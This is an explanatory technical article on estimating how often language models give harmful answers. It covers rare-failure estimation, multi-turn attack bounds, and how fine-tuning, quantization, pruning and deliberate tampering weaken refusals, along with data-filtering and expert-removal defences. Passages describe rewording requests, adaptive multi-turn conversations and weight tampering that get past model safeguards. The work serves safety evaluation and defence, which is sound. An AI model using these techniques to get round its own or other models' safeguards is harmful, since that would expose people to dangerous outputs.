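### What to hold fixed between scans

- **Goals and prompts:** Use the same harmful goals, and the same prompts in a fixed re-test. Keep a separate set out of training and selection.
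- **Attack and budget:** Keep the attack method, its version, the number of attempts and turns, and the stopping rule. An adaptive attack should search again with the same budget instead of reusing its old prompts.
- **Model settings:** Keep the system prompt, temperature, reasoning mode and maximum response length, and if possible the same software and hardware.
- **Judge:** Keep its version, instructions, threshold and temperature, and check its errors on both versions of the model.
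- **Counting rule:** Count responses or goals both times, and combine repeated attempts in the same way.

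## How can failures too rare to appear in a scan be estimated?

A scan that draws five responses to each prompt will almost always miss a failure that occurs once in 10,000 responses. By the 3/n rule, ruling out a rate that high takes about 30,000 responses to the same prompt with no failures, and a scan may have hundreds of prompts. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the lower end of a Clopper–Pearson interval is zero when none of the responses fail, so the scan can't distinguish a small risk from no risk.

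Several methods estimate the probability of these rare failures from far fewer samples than direct sampling would need. Each estimate applies only to prompts from a particular source, and an attacker can use other prompts.

### The risk of one prompt

Query-level risk is the probability that a model gives a harmful response to one fixed prompt, given the randomness in how it generates text. Angell and colleagues define it as

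$$Q(c) = P_{x \sim p(\cdot \mid c)}\big[h(x, c) = 1\big]$$

Here $c$ is the prompt, $x$ is a response drawn from the model's distribution $p$, and $h$ is the judge, which returns 1 for a harmful response.

The results mentioned earlier for Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo-3-7B come from a test of five models.

| Model | Requests answered harmfully, single response | At least once in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
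| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Repeated sampling can also change which of two models appears safer. With few samples per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but after about 1,000 samples per request it had given harmful answers to more.

In an invented example, model A has a 50% chance of failing on each of two prompts out of 100 and no chance of failing on the rest, while model B has a 0.1% chance of failing on all 100. With one response per prompt, A produces one failure on average and B produces 0.1, so B is safer for people who ask once. After 10,000 responses per prompt, B has almost certainly failed at least once on every prompt, while A has failed on only two, so A is safer against someone who keeps trying.

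*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) reports that this hidden risk makes up a larger share of the total in stronger, more safety-tuned models. Most of their risk comes from prompts that look safe when the model always picks its most likely response. Testing a single response per prompt may therefore be least informative for hardened models.

Judge errors also add up over 10,000 samples, but they probably explain little of these results. The judge flagged at least one response on only 17.9% of Olmo's requests, so if its errors were spread evenly, its false-positive rate on Olmo was at most about one in 50,000. Most of Llama's failures are probably real, unless the judge wrongly flags Llama's refusals much more often than Olmo's.

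### Importance sampling

Angell and colleagues reduce the number of samples needed by using importance sampling, a standard statistical method for rare events. They sample from a source in which the event is more common, then weight the results to correct for the difference.

1. Draw $k$ responses from a deliberately less safe version of the model.
2. Have the judge label each response as harmful or not.
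3. For each harmful response, divide the probability that the real model would write exactly that text by the probability that the less safe version would. This ratio is the response's weight.
4. Add up the weights and divide by $k$, counting harmless responses as zero.

With $p$ for the real model and $q$ for the less safe version, the estimate is

$$\hat Q(c) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p(x_i \mid c)}{q(x_i \mid c)}\, h(x_i, c)$$

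This gives the right answer on average because the $q$ in the weight cancels the extra chance of drawing a harmful response:

$$\sum_x q(x \mid c)\,\frac{p(x \mid c)}{q(x \mid c)}\,h(x,c) = \sum_x p(x \mid c)\,h(x,c) = Q(c)$$

The cancellation requires that the less safe version can produce every harmful response that the real model can.

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, and the real model's risk is one in 10,000.

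| Response | Probability, real model | Probability, less safe version | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 99.99% | 50% | counts as 0 |
| Harmful answer A | 0.008% | 30% | 0.000267 |
| Harmful answer B | 0.002% | 20% | 0.0001 |

Ten samples from the less safe version might contain five refusals, three copies of A and two of B. The estimate is then (3 × 0.000267 + 2 × 0.0001)/10, or 0.0001, which is the true rate. With six refusals and two copies each of A and B, the estimate would be about 0.00007, still close. Ten samples from the real model would contain no harmful answer 99.9% of the time.

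The method works badly if the less safe version rarely gives a harmful answer that the real model can give. If its probability of giving B were 0.1% instead of 20%, B's weight would be 0.02. Most sets of ten samples would miss B and give estimates slightly too low on average. About one set in 100 would contain B and give an estimate at least 20 times too high. A version too different from the real model therefore produces many harmful answers but unreliable estimates. Angell and colleagues compared candidate versions on a tenth of the requests and chose the one expected to give the least noisy estimates.

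### How much does it save?

Importance sampling matched the results of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It needed only 500 samples to estimate risks of around one in 10,000. At that rate, 500 direct samples would contain no failure 95% of the time. The method also worked for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and invented facts, both tested with harmless questions, and it helped most where the behaviour was rarest.

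The evidence is weaker for the smallest risks. Angell and colleagues compared their estimates with 10,000 direct samples per request and left out requests that produced no failures. More than a third of requests with a failure risk of one in 10,000 would be left out for this reason. Some of the published estimates are far smaller, including one of five in a trillion for Phi-4, which direct sampling can't confirm.

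The method also magnifies some judge errors. In the example above, a refusal has a ratio of about 2, because the real model refuses twice as often as the less safe version. If the judge wrongly flagged one refusal in 1,000 samples, the error would add 0.002 to the estimate, 20 times the true risk. A person should probably check any flagged response with a large ratio.

Angell and colleagues' method needs a model's weights, to make the less safe version, and the probability that the original model assigns to each response. Anyone can obtain both for an open-weight model, so outsiders can check a developer's estimates. But the five models were all finished releases, so the results don't show how much a hardening cycle lowers query-level risk.

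### Harmless rewording

Each of these estimates applies to one exact prompt and one way of sampling, so it does not apply if an attacker rewords the prompt.

Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, write 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests. Grok-3 refused to reword the other four, which concerned biosecurity. The rewordings were meant to keep each request's meaning, not to get around the tested model's defences, but they often changed the risk by several orders of magnitude.

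One request was for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. The table shows each model's estimated risk for the original wording and for the most harmful of the 25 rewordings.

| Model | Original wording | Most harmful rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0.00009% | 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.00001% | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.02% | 45% |

Getting a harmful answer from Llama would take nearly eight million attempts on average with the original request, but only three or four with the most effective rewording. These are extreme cases, each the worst of 25, but an attacker can also try 25 wordings. When Angell and colleagues sampled directly from the rewordings with the highest estimates, it did take fewer samples to get harmful answers, so the increases are not just an error in the weighting.

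Llama's near-zero risk estimate for the original request was accurate as far as anyone can tell, but it was a poor guide to how the model handles the subject. With the same number of samples, a developer will usually learn more by testing several wordings of each request than by estimating the risk for one wording very precisely.

### From one prompt to a deployment

After release, people will send the model many prompts that nobody tested. Suppose those prompts are independent draws from one distribution, and let $F(t)$ be the share of prompts in it with a query-level risk of at most $t$. The chance that all $n$ prompts stay at or below $t$ is $F(t)^n$, so

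$$P(\text{worst risk among } n \text{ prompts} > t) = 1 - F(t)^n$$

For example, if one prompt in 1,000 has a risk above 10%, then $F(0.1) = 0.999$. The chance that a random sample includes at least one such prompt is about 10% for 100 prompts, 63% for 1,000 and almost 100% for 10,000.

Angell and colleagues tested the formula on their 7,725 reworded prompts. They estimated $F$ from a random 30% and used it to predict the worst risk among prompts from the other 70%. The predictions were accurate, but the random split put different wordings of the same request in both parts, so this was a fairly easy test compared with predicting the risk of entirely new requests.

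The size of the test set also limits the formula. A set of 1,000 prompts probably doesn't contain any of the riskiest one in 100,000, so estimating $F$ that far out requires extrapolation.

### Extrapolating the largest risks

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from the riskiest prompts in a small test set. They use extreme-value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample.

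Let $Q_n$ be the risk that only one prompt in $n$ reaches or exceeds. Jones and colleagues assume that for large $n$ it follows

$$-\ln Q_n = C\,n^{-a}$$

where $C$ and $a$ are positive constants. They rank the test prompts by risk, fit the two constants to the top ten, and use the curve to predict $Q_n$ for a much larger $n$. On suitable logarithmic scales, this is the same as fitting a straight line and extending it.

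Suppose the riskiest one in 100 prompts has a risk of one in a million ($10^{-6}$), and the riskiest one in 1,000 has a risk of one in 10,000 ($10^{-4}$). The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. Under the formula, it shrinks by a third again with each further tenfold increase in $n$, to 2.67 and then 1.78. The predicted risk is about 0.2% for the riskiest one in 10,000 prompts and 1.7% for the riskiest one in 100,000. A test of 1,000 prompts with one response each would most likely have found no failures.

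To check such forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Repeatedly sampling responses to that many prompts would have taken a great deal of compute, so they mostly calculated the probability of one specific harmful sentence directly from the tested model's own probabilities. They tested two Claude models and their base models, using 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

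The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual worst risk 72% of the time. This rose to 86% for forecasts that used 900 prompts to predict the worst risk among 90,000. Some of the misses were very large, and the average error over all the forecasts was a factor of about 50. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the prompts instead of just the riskiest.

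The measured sentence is only one of many harmful answers a model could give. So in a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 or more full responses to each of 10,000 prompts and counted those that contained a key term. Their predictions were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. This is encouraging, but 100 samples can't measure a risk between zero and 1%, which left less room for very large errors. They also correctly predicted 75% of the time whether any prompt would have a risk above 50%.

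Small risks from many different prompts can also add up to a large risk for the whole deployment. Jones and colleagues forecast the probability of at least one harmful response when up to 500,000 prompts each get a single response. With 1,000 test prompts, their forecasts were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

All of these forecasts assume that the test prompts and the later prompts come from the same distribution, and that attackers don't adapt to the model. An attacker who notices which wordings come closest to working and writes more like them will produce a much larger share of risky prompts. The true worst risk could then be far above the forecast, even if the curve fits the test data perfectly. Fitting the curve to prompts from an adaptive attack would improve the forecast for that attack, but not necessarily for others.

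Forecasts also become less certain the further they extend beyond the test set. Jones and colleagues tested deployments up to about 1,000 times larger than the test set. They expect the method to work at billions of prompts but could not check this. Because the curve is fitted to only ten points, one unusual prompt can change the forecast considerably.

### Where the prompts come from

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) estimate how often a new model will misbehave in ordinary use by simulating its deployment. Their estimates predicted the rates in actual use better than estimates from prompts selected to cause trouble. The simulation remained informative when it started from public chat collections instead of a company's private logs, so developers of open-weight models could use it too. The approach assumes that future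 users will resemble past ones, which is reasonable for most people but not for an attacker with a new method.

The choice of prompts can change an estimate more than fiftyfold. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) measured how often models produce extremely long or repetitive responses to random prompts built from a small language model's vocabulary. For Qwen3.8-27B, the estimated chance of extreme repetition was 5.0% with prompts built from one small model and 0.09% with those from another. They warn that neither figure estimates how often the behaviour would occur in real use.

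The RareTrap method splits the estimate into a series of easier steps and doesn't need access to the target model's weights. It sends the model 1,000 random prompts, keeps the 10% that produce the most extreme responses, and generates variations of those prompts whose responses are at least as extreme. It repeats this until enough responses cross the chosen threshold, then multiplies the proportions from each step. In one test on Qwen3-14B, after two steps that each kept 10%, 33.1% of responses in the resulting group reached 20,000 tokens. The estimated rate was therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.331, or 0.33%.

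This method could be difficult to apply to harmful content because it needs a score that rises gradually towards failure. Length and repetition vary by degrees, but many judges give every refusal the same score. Eshra and colleagues note that ties can bias the estimate. An attacker also has no reason to use random strings of words, so a low failure rate on these prompts offers little reassurance about deliberate misuse.

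### Scoring the estimates

Much of this work builds on *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), which tested ways to estimate how likely a random input is to make a very small model choose a particular next token. Wu and Hilton used more than four billion random inputs to measure the true probabilities, which were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimation method could run the model only about 65,000 times.

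Importance sampling did best, this time by searching for inputs that produced the rare token. A second method fitted a probability distribution to the model's internal values and extended it beyond the observed range. It was less accurate, but it doesn't need to find any failures, so it could be useful when they are very hard to find. Both methods beat ordinary sampling. The inputs were tokens drawn independently from fixed lists, such as English words, so they would almost never form the connected text an attacker writes.

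To compare methods, Wu and Hilton used a score that depends on the ratio of the true probability $\theta$ to the estimate $\hat\theta$:

$$D = \frac{\theta}{\hat\theta} - \ln\frac{\theta}{\hat\theta} - 1$$

A perfect estimate scores zero. An estimate ten times too high scores 1.4 and one ten times too low scores 6.7, so the score penalizes falsely reassuring estimates more heavily. Searches that find no failure often return an estimate of exactly zero, which would score infinity. Wu and Hilton avoided this by adjusting the estimates using the true probabilities, which a developer wouldn't have in practice.

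Parulekar and Liu's *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (July 2026) proposed a score that stays finite at zero and lets the user choose how much more heavily to penalize underestimates than overestimates. The best method depended on this choice. The paper's new method won on two of three small models and tied on the third when both kinds of error counted about equally, but an older method that tends to overestimate did better when underestimates counted much more.

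A developer looking for catastrophic failures might sensibly prefer the method that overestimates their probability. But it overestimates most for the rarest events, so if hardening made a failure 100 times rarer, the estimates might show a much smaller improvement. These results come from models with one, two or four layers, far smaller than anything a developer would release.

An estimator's settings can also affect its accuracy. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) tested several versions of one method on an event with a directly measured probability of 9.06 in 100,000. The versions' average estimates ranged from 5.0 to 12.4 in 100,000. This is accurate enough to distinguish a risk of one in 10,000 from one in a million, but not to detect a hardening cycle that cut the risk by a third.

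### Bounds for whole conversations

Conversations are harder to cover because the number of possible ones grows quickly with length. With 100 questions to choose from, there are ten billion sequences of five. *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?* (Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) introduces C3LLM, a method that defines a probability distribution over such sequences, samples from it, and calculates a confidence interval for the chance that a random conversation produces a catastrophic response.

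They began with 68 harmful goals in chemistry, biology and cybercrime. For each goal, language models wrote 100 related but less openly harmful questions, and the researchers linked questions with similar meanings. They then sampled conversations in four ways:

- **Random:** unrelated questions in any order, each with a 20% chance of an added jailbreak.
- **Linked:** a chain of related questions.
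- **Targeted:** a chain that ends with a question close to the harmful goal.
- **Adaptive:** a chain that tends to move closer to the goal after an answer and further away after a refusal.

The table gives the median lower and upper limits of the 95% Clopper–Pearson intervals for the cybercrime goals on four open-weight models. Each interval is based on 50 conversations for one goal and sampling method, with GPT-4o judging the responses.

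| Model | Random | Linked | Targeted | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72–94% | 47–75% | 54–81% | 54–81% |
| Mistral Large | 65–89% | 40–69% | 53–81% | 57–83% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37–66% | 26–55% | 43–72% | 39–68% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9–31% | 23–51% | 31–60% | 32–61% |

GPT-OSS-120B looks far safer than DeepSeek-R1 in random conversations with added jailbreaks. Its failure rate is much higher in adaptive conversations than in random ones, and there the two models' intervals overlap. A developer who sampled only random conversations would have badly underestimated GPT-OSS-120B's weakness to a patient user, even with a statistically sound interval.

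With 50 conversations, C3LLM is better suited to common failures than to rare ones. Even if none of the 50 fails, the upper limit on the failure rate is 7.1%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take about 3,700 conversations without a failure for each goal and sampling method. Importance sampling could in principle reduce that number. Angell and colleagues describe a version for conversations that uses a simulated user, but they did not test it.

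A developer might instead estimate a conversation's risk from the risk of each turn. If the model has at least a 99% chance of being safe on each turn, whatever came before, it has at least a 90% chance of staying safe for ten turns and at least a 60.5% chance for fifty. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) tries to improve on this simple bound, which weakens exponentially as the conversation gets longer. It groups similar points in a conversation and accounts for how the model's margin of safety changes between turns. In tests on six models, the observed safety was higher than the guaranteed minimum. C3LLM avoids the problem by sampling and judging whole conversations.

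C3LLM's intervals hold only for its own questions and sampling rules. An attacker can write a question that isn't among the 100, or respond to what the model wrote and not just to whether it refused. They can also start again after a failed conversation. Fifty conversations without a failure are consistent with a 7% risk per conversation, which would give an attacker about an even chance of at least one success in ten independent tries.

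## What happens to the rate when someone changes the weights?

A residual failure rate applies only to the weights and settings that the developer tested, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can change both. The failure rate may then rise, fall or stay about the same, and readers can't predict which from the published figure.

Most reasons for changing a model are unrelated to safety. Users fine-tune it for a task, compress it to fit on a laptop, or write a new system prompt (standing instructions that the model reads before each conversation). Others tamper with it to stop it refusing requests. A developer mostly wants to know what typically happens after ordinary changes, but for tampering, the worst result a capable attacker can get is more important.

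A company that fine-tunes models for its customers can screen their training data or repair the model afterwards. The publisher of an open-weight model cannot enforce either measure (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026, *TamperBench*), so any protection has to be in the weights at release.

### Fine-tuning for a task

Several studies described in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) found that even harmless training data can weaken a model's refusals. *DataShield* (2026) suggests this is because harmless fine-tuning makes models more inclined to comply, even though their internal activity still clearly separates harmful requests from harmless ones.

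Harmless fine-tuning usually does less damage than deliberate tampering. Hossain and colleagues used a harm score from 0 to 1, similar to the one in *CHASE*. Llama-3-8B averaged 0.35 after harmless fine-tuning and 0.85 after malicious attacks. Both figures come from a search for the most damaging training settings, so a typical user's fine-tuning would probably score below 0.35. Fine-tuning can also lower the failure rate, as it did for Llama-3.2-3B in the control experiment by Gupta and colleagues.

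### Compression

Developers usually test a model at full precision, with 16 bits per weight. Many people instead run a 4-bit copy, which rounds each weight to one of sixteen values and takes about a quarter of the space. Someone other than the developer often makes this copy.

*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) compared three small models with their 4-bit copies on two tests. One used 400 jailbreak prompts. The other paired plainly harmful requests with the first few words of a compliant answer, to see whether the model would continue it. The table gives the change in compliance, in percentage points, according to an automatic judge.

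| Model | Jailbreak prompts | Compliant opening supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | −10.3 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | −2.3 | +6.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | +3.8 | −1.6 |

Only Llama's fall and Qwen2.5's rise were statistically significant. Llama's compliance with jailbreak prompts dropped from 45.0% to 34.8%, but its 4-bit copy also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so it hadn't become better at recognising harm. Qwen2.5's rise may be larger than the table shows, because the judge missed many harmful answers. Measured with human labels, it was 19.4 points, with a wide interval of 6 to 33.

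Kaya also tested random weight changes of the same size as the rounding errors. On average these had almost no effect, so the shifts came from the particular pattern of rounding. Another popular 4-bit format didn't change the refusals of either Llama or Qwen2.5, so knowing that a copy uses 4 bits isn't enough to predict how its refusals will change.

Much larger losses are possible. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested 45 compressed versions of six models, none larger than about 7 billion parameters. In ten of them, refusal of harmful requests fell by 11 to 68 points while the measured quality of ordinary answers held steady or improved. AWQ and GPTQ, two compression methods used for only 11 of the 45 versions, produced seven of the ten. In the worst case, a version of Llama-3.2-1B, the main quality score rose by more than eight points, so a user who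 checked only that score would have missed the drop in refusals.

The lightest compression, to formats with roughly five or more bits per weight, changed refusal rates by less than three points, as scored by a language-model judge. By the same scoring, the largest change across all versions was 57 points rather than 68, so the size of the worst losses depends on how one counts refusals.

Deleting weights to make a model smaller can also weaken its refusals. *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (2026) reports that removing 10% of Llama-3.2-1B's weights made it answer 9% of the harmful prompts it had previously refused, and removing 20% made it answer 14%. Storing weights at lower precision can introduce bias. In *Quantization Undoes Alignment* (2026), answers became biased on 6% to 21% of the test items that had shown no bias before the weights were reduced to 3 bits,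 and standard quality tests did not reveal the change.

### When to scan again

A model needs a new scan after any change to its weights before people rely on the old failure rate. It also needs one after a change to its system prompt or reasoning mode, even though the weights stay the same. Tests of general ability aren't a substitute, as Kadadekar's ten cases show.

As with a hardening cycle, the new scan should use the same prompts for both versions, including harmless ones. The verdicts on Kaya's 8-bit copies differed from those on the originals for 3% to 10% of prompts, but the changes went both ways and the overall rates barely moved. The overall rate therefore matters more than individual verdicts.

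A quick screen could help someone with dozens of versions to check. Kadadekar built one from changes in how a model words its refusals. It flagged all ten of the dangerous versions and marked 23 of the 45 as low-risk. But Kadadekar calibrated the screen on these same versions and warns that it would need recalibration elsewhere. For a widely used model, the publisher could scan the most popular compressed formats and release a separate rate for each.

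### How researchers measure resistance to tampering

Researchers measure resistance to tampering by attacking the weights and then scanning the result. Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with up to 8 billion parameters. They applied nine threats. Two were harmless fine-tuning, six involved training on harmful data, and one altered a model's internal activity while it ran.

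An attack can fail just because the attacker chose poor training settings. For each model and threat, Hossain and colleagues therefore ran an automated search over settings with 40 trials and kept the most harmful result. They excluded any version that had lost more than 10% of its original score on MMLU-Pro, the test of knowledge and reasoning. Without this limit, an attack that badly damaged the model could count as a success. In one case, Qwen3-8B seemed very harmful after tampering, but its MMLU-Pro score had fallen from 59% to 18%, so it might have been little use to an attacker.

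All 21 models had a worst-case harm score above 0.74. Models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and no special defences scored between 0.86 and 0.90. These scores are not attack success rates, and taking the highest of many trials favours lucky results. But the attacker didn't need to find one unusual weakness, since the six kinds of harmful training had average scores between 0.76 and 0.84.

Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama-3-8B with published defences. One defence, TAR, lowered the worst-case score by 0.12. However, even before tampering, the model defended with TAR answered only about 18% of MMLU-Pro questions correctly, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves to three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks while preserving the model's abilities.

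Some defences worked against a much weaker attack that used little training and very little harmful data. After tuning, a defence called Booster reduced Qwen3-8B's harm score under this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. That could be useful against accidental damage or a careless attacker, but not against a serious attacker.

Ordinary post-training has no consistent effect on tamper resistance. After tampering, post-trained models in the Qwen3 family were usually somewhat less harmful than their base models, but those in the Llama 3 family were usually more harmful. Hossain and colleagues did not test a model before and after a hardening cycle. Since defences designed specifically to resist tampering mostly failed, training on jailbreaks is unlikely to do much better.

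The main tests covered fairly small models. In preliminary tests, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3-70B reached harm scores of 0.86 to 0.93, so size alone probably doesn't protect a model.

### The safety gap

A tampered model may answer every harmful request and still be of little help if it doesn't know the answers. FAR.AI therefore measures knowledge as well as willingness. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, multiply a model's accuracy on questions about hazardous subjects, $A$, by the share of dangerous requests it complies with, $C$. The safety gap is how much this product increases when someone removes the safeguards:

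$$\text{safety gap} = A_{\text{after}}C_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{before}}C_{\text{before}}$$

Accuracy is measured on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber threats. Most of its questions are harmless in themselves, so models rarely refuse them. Compliance is measured on a separate set of openly dangerous questions.

Dombrowski and colleagues measured the biology gap in five Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Accuracy rose with size, from about 55% to about 85%. The original models typically complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests, although the 70-billion-parameter model complied more often. After safeguard removal, compliance rose to as much as 95%. Accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that safety training had mostly affected the models' willingness to answer, not their knowledge.

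If compliance were 5% before removal and 95% after it at both sizes, the gap would be about 0.50 for the smallest model and 0.77 for the largest. Both would look almost equally safe in an ordinary scan, with products of about 0.03 and 0.04, because both refuse nearly everything. Dombrowski and colleagues found that the gap also grew with model size in a second family, Qwen-2.5.

The product is only a rough measure. Each WMDP question has four options, so a model that knew nothing but always complied would still score about 0.25. A model may also be worse at writing dangerous instructions than at choosing the right answer to a harmless question. Removing safeguards can also damage other abilities. One of the two removal techniques typically lowered the quality of answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 points, while the other had almost no effect. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*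 (2025), a shorter account, notes that the toolkit doesn't cover other techniques, so it could miss a more damaging attack.

For an open-weight model, a hardening cycle that teaches refusals mainly lowers $C_{\text{before}}$. Lowering $A$ would also limit what an attacker gets after tampering.

### Leaving the knowledge out

One way to lower $A$ is to keep hazardous material out of pretraining. In *Deep Ignorance*, a study led by EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They flagged training documents that contained at least two terms related to biological threats. The stronger of their two filters removed every flagged document, about 8% to 9% of the collection. The weaker one used a classifier in the last part of pretraining to keep flagged documents that seemed harmless. Filtering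 added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. They scored close to chance on WMDP biology questions rewritten so that the model had to complete a statement without seeing the options. They also substantially resisted 10,000 steps of deliberate training on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. O'Brien and colleagues report that this is more than ten times the resistance of the best safeguards added after pretraining. Harmless fine-tuning left the filtered models' scores unchanged, but quickly undid circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a model's internal activity on hazardous subjects.

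Ten thousand steps isn't much training for someone who already has the equipment and skills. O'Brien and colleagues think good training data may be harder to get. WMDP and its related datasets cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material might be even harder to assemble, though nobody knows how much of it an attacker would need.

The evidence also comes from fairly weak models that weren't trained to follow instructions, and from short-answer tests of a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Attacks on the models' internal activity worked surprisingly well on the multiple-choice questions, but not on the completion version. A company that adopts a finished model can't filter the data it was pretrained on.

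### Removing knowledge from a finished model

REX, the method behind Safin-1.5's removable components, starts with a finished mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. For Safin, the developers added 16 experts to the 256 in each layer. They trained the router to send text about hazardous biology and cybersecurity to the new experts, and trained the original experts to handle general text without the new ones. They then deleted the new experts and used an existing unlearning method to weaken the hazardous knowledge that remained.

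The developers keep the deleted experts. When they train the model further, they put the experts back, train the whole model, and delete the experts again before release. New hazardous knowledge should then mostly end up in the experts they delete.

*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested REX on three other models. The table combines those results with the ones from *Safin-1.5* and shows accuracy on the WMDP biology questions, where guessing would score 25%. The last two columns show accuracy after the same amount of ordinary training, 250 million tokens.

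| Model | Original | After removal | Trained with the experts, which were then deleted | Trained without the experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safin-1 | 82.6% | 36.2% | 40.8% | 64.0% |
| Qwen3.5 | 83.2% | 32.4% | 42.8% | 63.0% |
| Intern-S2 | 83.4% | 29.6% | 55.0% | 64.6% |
| Gemma 4 | 78.9% | 33.6% | 41.3% | 55.7% |

Most of the removal lasted when the developers trained the model with its experts in place. On Safin, the effect also survived a later round of ReSI, after which the biology score was 43.68%. The cybersecurity score was 33.17%, compared with 58.33% for the original. The same unlearning method did much worse without the removable experts, lowering Safin's biology score to 56.9% before ordinary training brought it back to 81.7%. Jin and colleagues compared REX with nine such methods, and every usable one ended with a higher score than REX after further training.

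The last column is more relevant to someone who downloads the weights, because they don't have the deleted experts. Without those experts, ordinary training still recovered about half to two-thirds of the lost biology score, even though Jin and colleagues had removed the life-science material from their training data. Someone who deliberately trained on hazardous text would probably recover more. REX therefore keeps the knowledge out better during the developer's own updates than after release.

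Removal also makes the models less useful to legitimate users. In the three models that Jin and colleagues tested, biology and health made up 15% of the questions on MMLU, a general knowledge test, but accounted for 57% to 75% of the loss after biology removal. Putting the deleted experts back raised Qwen3.5's score from 32.4% to 80.8%, so a leak of those experts could undo much of the protection.

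### Which failures can missing knowledge prevent?

Filtering training data helps most when a harmful answer depends on precise facts that appear in a small share of the documents, such as specialised laboratory techniques. It helps much less with failures that need no special knowledge. A model can write an abusive message or a phishing email using ordinary language skills, and an agent can follow a malicious instruction hidden in a web page without knowing anything dangerous. O'Brien and colleagues found that models from another project, which had filtered toxic and other harmful text out of its training data, did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than unfiltered models. They suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge but not for general tendencies, such as toxicity or a willingness to help with harmful requests.

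An ordinary scan may therefore show little benefit from removing knowledge, and REX alone left Safin's failure rate on WildJailbreak unchanged. A model without the relevant facts may also comply with a dangerous request by inventing a useless answer, which a judge could still count as a failure. A developer who removes hazardous knowledge should test for that knowledge directly and report the result beside the failure rate.

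Filtering knowledge out of the training data also offers little protection when someone supplies the facts. O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage containing the answer to each question, as a search tool might, and the models then answered well. Adding circuit breaking made the models resist this too, but every defence failed when the researchers combined the passages with fine-tuning.
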